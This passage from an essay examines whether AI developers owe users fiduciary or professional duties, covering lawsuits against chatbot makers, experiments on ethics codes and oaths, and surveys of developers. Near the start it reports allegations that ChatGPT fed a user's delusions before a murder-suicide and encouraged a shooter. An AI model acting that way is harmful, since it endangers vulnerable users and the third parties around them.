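The parties settled *Garcia* before any court decided whether the claims were true. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* concludes that courts have not adopted a general theory of what AI companies owe their users. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, another suit over chatbot safety, the court had not decided whether the company owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the harm. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports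 that a San Francisco court brought twelve cases against OpenAI together in February 2026. The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* and settles only how the courts will handle the cases.

Another lawsuit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the lawsuit while a similar state case continued, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him explaining that he doubted the state case would resolve the federal one. He did not rule on what OpenAI owed the man or his mother.

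The mother's death raises the question of duties to third parties. So does a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Human professionals sometimes have such a duty. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. The court based this duty on the therapist's special relationship with the patient, and courts would have to decide whether a company can have such a relationship with a chatbot's user.

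Some duties, such as the duty not to defame people, apply even without a relationship. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations of sexual assault that he attributes to its chatbot Bard, as Claims Journal reported. Such duties give third parties some protection without making anybody their fiduciary.

These rulings weaken the part of the fourth premise which holds that AI developers face no sanctions, because companies now face lawsuits that could be expensive. They don't establish a duty of loyalty like a doctor's, since a company can meet ordinary product safety standards and still design a chatbot to put its own interests before the user's. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called in November for legislation to give chatbot companies a duty of care.

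### A chatbot that presents itself as an adviser

The Canadian law professor Ian Kerr suggested in 2001 that internet providers might be fiduciaries, according to TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*. Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain later proposed that digital platforms should owe their users loyalty, care and confidentiality, but their proposal never became law.

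In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), William Marks argues that fiduciary law requires a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation of power and vulnerability that comes from trust. He says a social network has none of these, while AI systems often have all three because companies market them as advisers, therapists and companions. He therefore argues that courts can find fiduciary duties under existing law by looking at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how users rely on it.

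The argument is unusual in that a chatbot can create the duty by what it tells the user. If it presents itself as the pastor's medical adviser and wins his trust, its deployer becomes responsible for honouring that trust. The deployer would have to avoid kickbacks and self-dealing, keep the user's information confidential, and not exploit the user's emotional dependence. It would also owe competence suited to what the system was built to do. Standard terms of service could not cancel these duties. But the duties would cover only what the system had taken on, so the deployer would not acquire all of a doctor's obligations.

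Courts already hold some companies to their chatbots' statements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that case concerned careless misinformation, and a fiduciary duty demands much more. A company could object that it never undertook to act for the user, especially if its chatbot posed as a doctor despite being trained not to. Marks would presumably answer that the user's trust is just as real and that the company chose to release the product. A court that interprets the undertaking requirement strictly might not accept this. An Australian court would probably also refuse to treat competence as a fiduciary matter, given *Breen*.

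Under Marks's theory, companies could easily reduce their legal exposure by making chatbots disclaim any professional role in every conversation. This would help users who take the warning seriously. Others would still ask about symptoms such as chest pain and trust the answers, but Marks's case for a duty towards them would be weaker because the chatbot had never claimed professional authority.

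His argument also covers only people who deal with the system, since a loan applicant who never talks to a chatbot cannot come to trust it. Because the duties fall on the deployer, a developer at the company would still owe loyalty only to the employer. That loyalty might become easier to reconcile with the user's interests, since an engineer who objected to a manipulative design could tell the company that the design would breach its own legal duty.

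## Experiments on codes, oaths, fiduciary duties and licences

Disciplinary records show how often boards and courts punish professionals, but not whether the threat of punishment changes conduct. Comparing doctors with AI developers doesn't show this either, because the two groups differ in training, pay and reasons for choosing the work, as well as in their duties. Researchers can avoid this problem in a laboratory by giving a code or an oath to people chosen at random. Outside the laboratory, they look for natural experiments, in which a law or an accident imposed a duty on some practitioners but not on similar ones nearby.

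### Showing programmers a code

Mittelstadt doubts that the ACM's code affects software engineers, and he cites an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM's code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then answered the same eleven dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. Most of the dilemmas came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum.

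Two of the dilemmas resembled public scandals. In one, the participant could take company data home on a personal drive or stay late to finish the work. In the other, the participant could write software that evades a test, much as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions inspections. The code made almost no difference to either:

| Answer | Professionals with the code | Professionals without it | Students with the code | Students without it |
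|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay late rather than take the data home | 41 of 49 | 47 of 56 | 27 of 29 | 32 of 34 |
| Write the test-evading software | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 |

McNamara and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the eleven dilemmas, among students or professionals. Indifference to ethics cannot explain the answers. Of the 105 professionals, 100 said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, yet 42 said they would write the test-evading software.

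The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about fifty professionals in each group, a standard calculation suggests that it could reliably have detected only a shift of at least roughly 27 percentage points in answers to a dilemma. The group without the code had also just heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no appeal at all. The participants said what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. The researchers had wanted to ask about real decisions, but people in pilot interviews were reluctant to discuss their own.

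Remembering the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more than reading the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal after the questionnaire had been willing to write the software, and the other students were significantly more likely to be willing. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so students who follow the news may have been more careful to begin with. Still, a developer may recognise a bad request more easily after hearing of a similar one that ended badly than after reading that the public good is paramount.

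Findings on codes in other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two in which a code made no significant difference. A meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), covering more than thirty years of research on unethical choices at work, suggests a reason for the disagreement. They separated the effect of having a code from the effect of enforcing it. Strong enforcement was associated with fewer unethical choices, but having a code had no detectable effect of its own.

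This result fits Mittelstadt's view that sanctions make professional ethics effective, and it may explain why a code without an enforcer had no effect on McNamara's programmers. But much of the underlying research compares organisations at one point in time. A manager who enforces the code may also hire honest people and set a good example, and such studies cannot easily separate the effect of enforcement from the effects of hiring and example. *Good apples in good barrels*, a later article, notes that only a limited number of studies measured enforcement.

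The same article argues that conscientious people respond most to enforcement. This is hard to explain if sanctions work only as threats, because conscientious people presumably need threatening least. They may respond because they take enforcement as a sign that the organisation means what its code says.

### Reminding people of their profession

Mittelstadt assumes that membership of a profession improves conduct by giving people shared values, but whether it does depends on what those values are. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested bankers, who share an occupational culture that is not centred on a patient. According to the German science news service idw, they recruited about 200 bank employees, including 128 from one large international bank who had worked in banking for an average of 11.5 years.

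The researchers asked a randomly chosen group of the employees about their jobs and the others about everyday matters such as watching television. Each employee then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. A winning toss paid $20, so anyone could earn up to $200 by lying. Nobody could identify an individual liar, but a large group of honest people should report wins about half the time. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should have been equally honest, so a difference between them must have come from the questions or from chance.

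Discover Magazine's *Bankers Bad Behavior Is Driven by Workplace Culture* recounts that the bank employees who had answered everyday questions reported wins on 51.6% of tosses, close to what honest people would report. Those who had been reminded of their profession by questions about their jobs reported 58.2%. Cohn and colleagues estimated that 26% of this second group had cheated. They ran the same test on 222 university students, and questions about banking did not make the students any less honest.

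Other researchers could not reproduce this result elsewhere. Maurer used the same design in a small sample of regional cooperative banks in Germany and found no sign of greater dishonesty among their employees. In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the main test in 2015 and 2016 and found that bankers who had thought about their work were not significantly more dishonest than those who had not. In *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, Stöckl (2015) argued that the original data allow for a different explanation.

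The failures to replicate also have a weakness, because banks could refuse to take part. Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks. Only two agreed, both commercial banks, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Many of the others worried about unflattering results, and Rahwan and colleagues expected that only banks with a sound culture had agreed. Cohn and colleagues made the same point in their reply, and added that the bank they had studied traded and invested, unlike the commercial bank in the later work.

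Together, these experiments do not support the claim that banking as a whole makes people dishonest. They fit better with the idea that culture varies between employers, though chance could also explain a single positive result from 128 people. If employers shape conduct this much, organising an occupation into a profession would not produce one moral community. Developers would absorb the norms of their own company, which could be better or worse than the profession's.

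Medicine's norms seem to have the effect Mittelstadt expects. Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter (2015) had future doctors make choices that traded their own earnings against the benefit to a patient and the total benefit to everyone involved. Reading a reminder of the norms in the Hippocratic tradition beforehand made them give more weight to the patient and less to their own earnings. Since the researchers decided who saw the reminder, the change cannot reflect the kind of person who chooses medicine.

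The reminder also made the future doctors care less about the total benefit. Patients may want this from their doctor, but it would be a doubtful gain in a decision like the bank's choice of loan threshold, where helping one person often means refusing another. A developer with a strong norm of loyalty to one party might ignore everyone else more readily than one without it. The experiment's main weakness is that people who have just read a professional norm can guess what the researchers hope to see. Practising doctors also face these choices for decades, under far stronger financial pressure than a student in an experiment.

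### Oaths of honesty

An oath adds a personal promise to a shared norm. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 oaths in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024). They asked 44 expert researchers to propose, evaluate and select the wordings, and recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game for money. Players could keep more of what they earned by under-reporting their income to a tax authority. Some took one of the oaths before playing, and others took none.

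Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the most successful nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect. The experts predicted the results better than lay people did, but neither group identified the most effective oaths. A committee drafting an oath for a profession therefore shouldn't trust its own sense of which wording will work.

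The oath experiment averaged almost a thousand people per oath, about twenty times as many as in each group of professionals in McNamara's experiment on the ACM's code. McNamara's experiment was too small to detect effects as small as those of the oaths. The apparent advantage of oaths over codes may therefore partly reflect the difference in sample size.

Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* observes that oaths in court and in Dutch banking are backed by penalties, so they can't show the effect of the promise alone. Zickfeld's players faced no penalty for breaking their word, and some of the oaths still reduced cheating. This counts against the strongest version of Mittelstadt's third premise, that norms have no effect without sanctions. But the players took the oath just before they had a chance to cheat, for small sums, in a game that ended soon afterwards,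 whereas a doctor may swear an oath once, at graduation, and face temptation twenty years later.

Smaller experiments give less encouraging results. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports studies in several countries, found that an oath lowered the odds of a dishonest act by about a fifth. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and well below the estimates in earlier meta-analyses. In one of the studies the oath increased dishonesty, possibly because people resented having to take it.

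The same series of studies found that commitment to another individual did not affect dishonesty. Mittelstadt argues that practitioners' conduct is aligned because they have a particular person to serve, and this result does not support that claim. It is not strong evidence against it either, since feeling committed to someone is different from holding power over that person's health or savings.

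*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* studies a situation closer to a relationship of trust. One player sends another a message that can be true or false, and the other must decide what to do without knowing the facts. Offering senders a truth-telling oath reduced dishonest messages from 56% to 41%. This result is statistically fragile, since chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 7% of the time. There is firmer evidence on consistent honesty, as more than three times as many senders told the truth in both of their games when offered the oath.

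The oath also cut selfish lies, which enriched the sender at the receiver's expense, by more than half, but it had a weaker effect on lies that benefited both players. A promise of honesty may therefore protect the person who relies on it but do little to prevent lies that suit both sides. Many of the difficult cases in AI development are of this second kind. For example, a bank and its software vendor can both gain from overstating the accuracy of a loan model, while the applicants who lose out have no part in the discussion.

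### Making brokers into fiduciaries

People who break an oath in a laboratory face little penalty, but people who breach a fiduciary duty can be sued for damages. The best evidence on fiduciary duties comes from the sale of deferred annuities in the United States, which are retirement products in which a customer's money grows for some years before the insurer pays it out. Advisers registered both as brokers and as investment advisers owe their clients a federal fiduciary duty in every state. Those registered only as brokers must treat customers fairly and recommend something suitable, but may favour the suitable product that pays them the highest commission. Courts in some states, however, have ruled that brokers are fiduciaries too.

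Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used these rulings as a natural experiment. A large financial company gave them records of every deferred annuity it sold between 2013 and 2015. They concentrated on 22,472 contracts from counties along borders where a state with the duty meets a state without it. People on the two sides of such a border tend to be similar, and the company offered all its advisers products with the same features. The calculation then went as follows:

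1. Brokers on the side with the duty sold contracts that returned 0.20 percentage points more a year, after adjustment for risk, than brokers on the other side.
2. Some of that gap might have come from other differences between the states, such as richer customers. Advisers with both registrations owed the same duty on both sides, so the researchers used them to measure those other differences. Their contracts returned 0.06 points less on the side where brokers were fiduciaries.
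3. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives an effect of about 0.25 points, allowing for rounding.

The average contract in the sample returned 2.8% a year, so the duty raised returns by roughly a tenth. The increase is worth about $300 in the first year on a typical broker's sale of about $119,000. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half a percentage point. Brokers with the duty sold fewer variable annuities, which are complex and easy to misuse, and more of a simpler kind of annuity that protects the customer against losses.

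The design would fail if careful customers sought out fiduciaries, because the returns would then reflect the customers rather than the duty. Bhattacharya and colleagues think this unlikely, since surveys show that many people assume every adviser is a fiduciary and can't tell which kind they have. They also found no significant difference across the border in clients' ages or the amounts they invested. The main weakness is that all the contracts came from one seller. The returns are also calculated by assuming that each customer makes the best use of the contract, though allowing for some customers to cash in early barely changed the estimate.

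The duty reduced the number of brokerage firms in a county by 16%. Opponents of fiduciary rules argue that the rules only add expenses for training, insurance and compliance, which drive firms out without improving anyone's advice. If that were true, some of the advice on offer should disappear and nothing better should replace it. But Bhattacharya and colleagues found that brokers under the duty began giving better advice than brokers had been giving without it. They estimated that firms mostly left because of the fixed costs, while the pressure to give better advice usually led firms to change their behaviour and stay.

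They also simulated barring firms known to give poor advice. This did less good than a stricter fiduciary duty, even on pessimistic assumptions about the duty's costs, because the remaining firms could carry on as before. Although this is the prediction of an economic model, it suggests that changing what ordinary practitioners do may matter more to clients than expelling the worst ones.

A proposed federal rule provides a second test. Insurers usually pay brokers more for selling expensive annuities, and Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, estimated that sales responded four times as strongly to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the Department of Labor proposed in 2016 to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%, as sales became more sensitive to what the products cost investors.

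The fall is much larger than the effect in the border counties, but the two are different measures, and sales of one kind of product can halve while the average customer's return improves only a little. The fall is also weaker evidence of cause, because the proposal covered the whole country and left no similar states without it for comparison. Other market changes around that time could account for some of the drop. Still, it is striking that brokers and insurers reacted to a duty they only expected. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018.

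Brokers lacked most of what Mittelstadt admires in medicine. They worked on commission, and Congress never made them fiduciaries because the law had long treated them as people who took orders. Yet when courts imposed a fiduciary duty on them, many gave better advice. This counts against one part of his argument, since an occupation apparently doesn't need centuries of shared ethical tradition before a duty of loyalty can work. But it supports his claim that such a duty can change conduct in a business where commercial pressure is strong.

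The annuity studies can't separate the effect of the duty from the effect of its enforcement. A fiduciary rule gives unhappy clients stronger grounds for complaints, arbitration and lawsuits, which take up an adviser's time and money even when the adviser wins. Most clients didn't know their adviser's legal status but benefited anyway, so the effect didn't depend on their raising the duty with their adviser.

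Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019) came closer to isolating the effect of enforcement. A law passed after the financial crisis moved supervision of medium-sized investment advisers from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to state regulators. The advisers kept their fiduciary duty, but complaints against them rose by 30 to 40% relative to those against larger advisers, who stayed under the SEC. Advisers most likely became less careful under weaker supervision, which would agree with the research on codes. But clients may have complained more for other reasons, such as finding a state office easier to approach.

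### Licences for midwives and home repairs

A licence controls who may practise rather than how practitioners treat the people they serve. In the early twentieth-century United States, midwives, many with little formal training, attended a large share of births. States and cities began requiring midwives to hold licences at different times between 1900 and 1940. Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees (2020) compared the change in maternal deaths in places that had just adopted such a law with the change over the same years in places that had not. Licensing reduced maternal mortality by about 7%.

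Staggered timing helps because a nationwide improvement, such as better hospitals, would reduce deaths in places with and without the licensing law. But it doesn't remove the effect of other local reforms made at the same time. A city that started to license midwives might also have cleaned up its water or hired public-health nurses that year. Death records from that period are also incomplete.

Licensing appears to have done much less for people who hire plumbers or painters today. Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson (2020) studied a large website where customers find workers for jobs in the home. The site marked a worker's licence as verified once it had checked it, so some customers saw the worker before the licence was marked and others saw the same worker afterwards. Customers hardly reacted to a verified licence, though they reacted strongly to prices and reviews. Across occupations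 and states, stricter licensing rules went with less competition and higher prices, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A family could not try several midwives and compare the results, and an incompetent midwife could kill, whereas customers on a website can read what hundreds of earlier customers thought of a painter. But ratings are a poor measure of safety, since a customer can see whether an electrician was polite and punctual but not whether the hidden wiring will start a fire. Licensing probably helps most where mistakes are serious, customers can't judge the work and some practitioners lack basic training.

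Some AI systems, such as chatbots that answer medical questions, meet the first two conditions. The third condition fits AI developers badly. Leading companies already hire people with advanced technical training, and an examination would do little about a company's decision to release a product early. Neither study measured the effect of being able to lose a licence, which is the part of licensing Mittelstadt's argument relies on. The gains from midwifery laws could have come entirely from keeping untrained people out of the profession.

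### Teams and distant harms

The people in these studies were programmers, students, bankers, online volunteers, brokers, midwives and tradespeople. AI developers differ from most of them in two ways that Mittelstadt emphasises. They work in large teams, often across several disciplines and countries, and the people their decisions harm are usually far away.

Mittelstadt cites research in which distance from potential victims made professionals more likely to act unethically. A broker who recommends an annuity normally deals with the buyer, and the future doctors in the Hippocratic experiment made decisions about one patient at a time. But the developers of the loan model never meet the applicants. Appeals to conscience, including oaths and reminders of professional norms, are therefore likely to work less well on them than on doctors, although we can't tell from these experiments how much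 less.

Distance also weakens legal duties, in this case by hiding mistakes from the people they harm. Brokers had reason to fear complaints because their clients received statements and could eventually see that an investment had done badly. Refused loan applicants can't see the model's mistakes, so they don't know when they have grounds to complain. For a duty towards applicants to work, someone else would have to look for the errors, such as an auditor with access to the model's results.

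The Volkswagen affair shows how both problems can arise in ordinary software. McNamara and colleagues recount that engineers objected to their managers about the software that recognised an emissions test, but did not take their concerns to the authorities. The company had paid $30 billion by 2017, and the excess pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States. Because that figure is statistical, no engineer could have pointed to a particular victim. The engineers also seem to have known that the software was wrong, so they needed a safe way to take the matter further, and a clearer statement of principle would have added little.

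Mittelstadt also notes that people can rarely trace a fault in an AI system to a single developer. This weakens oaths and personal sanctions, because each developer can believe that somebody else made the decision that mattered. Every experiment described here on codes, oaths or identity measured choices that individuals made alone.

The same limitation may hide the benefit Davis saw in a shared code, that it makes a bad order easier to refuse. McNamara's participants each answered alone, as employees of an imaginary company, with no colleagues to back them up. The experiment could show whether reading the code changes a person's opinion of a dilemma, but not whether it helps twelve engineers in a meeting refuse together. To test that, researchers would have to give the code to whole teams and have a manager ask them to do something improper.

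Duties that bind a company avoid the problem of dividing responsibility among its staff. In the annuity market, the duty fell on individual advisers, but their firms decided on training, insurance and compliance, and the duty led some firms to leave the market. An AI company with a similar duty to its users could turn it into release criteria and tests that apply to everyone on a team, whatever each developer privately believes. Of all the results here, the one from the border counties probably applies best to AI, especially to products such as financial or medical chatbots, where one person relies on one source of advice.

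Testing this directly will be difficult. A company often releases the same model everywhere, so if one state imposed a duty of loyalty on chatbots, the company might change its product in every state, leaving researchers unable to compare states. They could instead compare chatbots that the law covers with similar products that it exempts. They would also need access from the companies. The absence of 25 financial institutions from Rahwan's study suggests that the AI companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree.

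## What AI developers say they owe, and to whom

Part of Mittelstadt's fourth premise is that AI developers have no common aim. Statutes and court rulings can't settle this, because people may share an aim that nobody has imposed on them. Researchers have asked developers what worries them, what they think their work is for, and what they would refuse to build. They have also studied what developers praise in their own papers.

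Developers' answers about what they owe are easy to misread. Suppose the developers of the bank's loan model let the bank choose threshold A, which earns more but rejects more applicants who would have repaid. The developers may not care about those applicants. They may care but disagree with one another, with some putting the bank first and others wanting to protect weaker borrowers from debt. Or they may all agree that creditworthy applicants come first but be overruled by a manager.

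An outsider cannot tell from the model whether its developers were indifferent, divided over whose interests should prevail, or united but overruled by their employer. Indifference or division would support Mittelstadt's claim, but being overruled would not, since developers can share an aim that their employer stops them from pursuing. Indifferent developers might need different training, and divided ones might need a procedure for settling whose interests prevail. A united team that keeps being overruled needs protection from its employer.

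### Few developers are indifferent

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London emailed a survey invitation to 99,516 people, picked at random from people who had recently published AI papers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) and believe the survey is the largest of AI researchers yet. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the questionnaire. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited, and 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

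Two thirds of respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems "should be held responsible for the real-world impacts of those systems". When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3,718 people wrote an answer, and only 1.4% of the answers expressed no worry. People who never think about the subject probably deleted the email, so indifference must be more common than this. But indifference was also rare in an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. In that survey, Bao, Calice and Brossard classed 0.2% of the scientists as indifferent to AI's risks and benefits, compared with 3.1% of the public.

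The statement about responsibility is vague. "Creators" could mean engineers, managers or companies, and "responsible" could mean liable in court or merely open to criticism. The statement also leaves out whom they are responsible to. A university researcher could agree with it while thinking only of a large company's responsibility.

Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the surrounding Bay Area, most of them at large technology firms. They did not limit the survey to people who work on AI. Of these developers, 78% agreed that technology can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as civil liberties and fair elections, and over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

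Griffin, Green and Welie (2024), in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, interviewed 40 people from several continents who build AI systems. Of the 37 they asked, 27 said that within the past five years they had been unsure what was ethical while working with a dataset or a model. The participants had volunteered to talk about ethics, so they were probably more thoughtful about it than their colleagues. Even so, the evidence does not support the view that developers do not care about ethics.

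### Whom the work is for

People named a wide range of worries to the UCL researchers. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6% of answers, followed by careless or inappropriate use, misinformation and the loss of jobs. This variety is only weak evidence that developers lack a common aim. Doctors asked for their greatest worry about medicine might name costs, errors, staff shortages or drug resistance, and still agree that they work for the patient's health.

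Griffin and colleagues came closer to testing Mittelstadt's claim. They asked the 40 developers whether their occupation aimed at a higher good, as medicine aims at health. The answers included efficiency, optimisation, the time people spend on a platform and making money. The most common answer, from ten people, was that the aim depends on the industry. A developer in a hospital would aim at health, one in a law firm would aim at justice, and one at a weapons manufacturer might aim only at accuracy.

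If those ten are right, AI developers can borrow an aim from the field they work in, and someone who builds a diagnostic tool might come to share the doctors' aim. Some evidence suggests that this doesn't happen automatically. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* reports interviews at three Finnish healthcare start-ups, which the interviewers chose because they expected ethics to receive more attention there. One answer was "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule". Developers of a general-purpose chatbot can't borrow an aim in this way, because a company may sell the chatbot to hospitals, law firms and arms manufacturers.

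The developer who talked about the schedule put the employer first. Employers also decide much of what developers work toward. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, 81% of respondents said that the personal beliefs of the chief executive or founder influenced their products a great deal or a fair amount.

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on a 2022 online survey of 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns, and on interviews with 21 of them. Contractors and consultants described compromising on ethics to please clients, because future contracts depended on it. Users' interests could be neglected when no customer had raised them. When one engineer suggested that her company's virtual-reality product should offer different skin colours and work for people with one hand, as a well-known rival's did, her colleagues replied that nobody had asked for it.

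Many of the engineers' worries concerned affected third parties. The most common, reported by 17 people, was military use, and several feared that their software would help to kill civilians. But few developers seem to consult the people affected. When Griffin and colleagues asked developers where they turned, or would turn, with an ethical problem, 15 named colleagues and 11 named managers. Only one would have asked the community that the system affected. None would have consulted a code of ethics, which fits McNamara's finding that the ACM's code made no measurable difference to programmers' choices.

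### Artists, writers and the public

Developers' views on training data show how they weigh the interests of AI companies against those of one group of third parties, the writers and artists whose work the models learn from. Only a quarter of the UCL respondents would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted some restriction, either requiring companies to get permission or letting creators opt out. Researchers in industry were almost as likely as academics to insist on explicit permission (43% compared with 47%). The gap would probably be wider if employers determined what researchers thought they owed to outsiders.

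Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public. They found that 31% of the practitioners but only 4% of the public favoured allowing companies to train on copyrighted work without consent. They suggest that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, since faster development can bring them higher pay and promotion while other people's jobs are at risk.

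This gap may partly reflect how they recruited respondents, through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people exchange survey answers. The UCL comparison shows no such gap among people who had an opinion, as about half of both the researchers and the British public wanted explicit permission. When all respondents are counted, 37% of the public wanted it, a smaller share than among researchers, but a quarter of the public answered "don't know".

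On copyright, most developers favour protecting outsiders, but a substantial minority does not. The minority matters because a common aim needs more than majority support. A surgeon who thinks the hospital's budget comes before the patient would be breaking a rule that colleagues recognise, whereas a developer who favours unrestricted training is taking one side of an open debate.

It is also unclear whether most developers would always side with the public. Selling and Strimling (2026), in *Shaping AI from within*, conclude from earlier studies and new data that AI developers' values and ideological leanings differ significantly from those of the wider public. If developers alone interpret a duty to serve the public, they could make decisions that the public dislikes, and many may want to be the only ones interpreting it. According to a summary by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation,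 *Visions, values, voices* (2025), researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which suggests they would give the public a say in how people use AI but less of one in what gets built.

### Humanity and catastrophic risk

When the risk is a catastrophe, AI developers' duty can be to humanity, as a doctor's is to a patient. In 2024, though, only about 3% of the UCL respondents named extinction or a similar disaster as their main worry. Respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) was inevitable were more likely to worry about such a disaster or about losing control of AI (5%, compared with 1% of the others). The others worried more about hype.

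This disagreement is more about facts than about whom developers should serve. A researcher who thinks AGI is a fantasy has no reason to worry about it, but could value human survival as much as anyone. Two doctors can likewise share an aim while disagreeing about whether a drug is dangerous. Evidence can narrow disagreements like these, but better forecasts would not settle whether a developer should favour the bank or its applicants.

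Opinion may already be changing. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). These figures don't measure how far opinion has shifted since 2024, because someone can want slower development without regarding extinction as the greatest worry. But they suggest that many developers could agree on a duty to prevent disasters.

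AI developers seem to agree more readily on what to forbid than on whom to serve. A 2019 survey about governance drew responses from 524 researchers who had published at the two largest machine-learning conferences, a response rate of 17%. They overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to work on military logistics. They trusted scientific and international organisations more than most companies to manage AI in the public interest, and trusted national militaries little. Medicine also has prohibitions, such as the rule against taking part in torture, but they supplement a positive aim, whereas prohibitions may be most of what AI developers have in common.

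### What research papers praise

Papers show what researchers emphasise when trying to impress other researchers, rather than what they say when asked about ethics in a survey. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues examined 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences whose authors took part in the 2019 survey. They marked each sentence that presented a quality of the work as desirable, and recorded how the papers justified their projects.

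*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) summarises an early version of the study, in which performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers. Other values included generalisation (working well on new data), efficiency and novelty. In the published version, 15% of the papers connected their project to a need in society and 1% discussed possible harm.

These researchers plainly share the aim of building models that work better, run faster and succeed on new problems, and they can judge one another's results by those standards. MacIntyre attributes this kind of aim to a practice, and it does not put any person or group first. Abeba Birhane argues in her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), that even a value such as accuracy, which may look purely technical, is not politically neutral. For example, a bank that rewards the developers of its loan model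 for accuracy has to decide whether a mistaken refusal counts as much as a mistaken loan, and that decision affects applicants whether or not anyone discusses it.

The study is weaker evidence about motives. Authors write what reviewers reward, and a researcher who hopes to improve cancer screening may still write an image recognition paper about error rates. Biochemistry papers often don't mention patients either. The sampled papers also date from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and NeurIPS didn't require authors to discuss the wider effects of their work until 2020. The lack of discussion of harm in these papers is therefore better evidence of the field's customs at the time than of its researchers' moral concerns today.

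### When developers agree but cannot act

Miklian and Hoelscher asked developers what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could help spy on citizens. Seventy-four percent said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or take the matter to someone more senior. People tend to make themselves look principled in surveys, so the share who would actually resist may be smaller.

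The 74% were not necessarily indifferent, since regret was common in the same sample, but their answers don't show why they chose as they did. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that developers comply because of pressure at work, a sense of duty or the belief that someone else would do the job anyway. Some may also have thought the example defensible, since many ordinary security features could be misused for surveillance.

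One engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues had to write software that rounded off the map coordinates of houses when checking whether they were eligible for insurance. He realised that the rounding would wrongly deny some owners cover, which he took seriously because he had lost belongings in a flood himself. He proposed a third answer, "maybe", which would send houses near a boundary for a further check. The client said she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he resigned. A clearer common aim would not have helped him, because he already cared, knew whose interests should come first, and had a simple solution.

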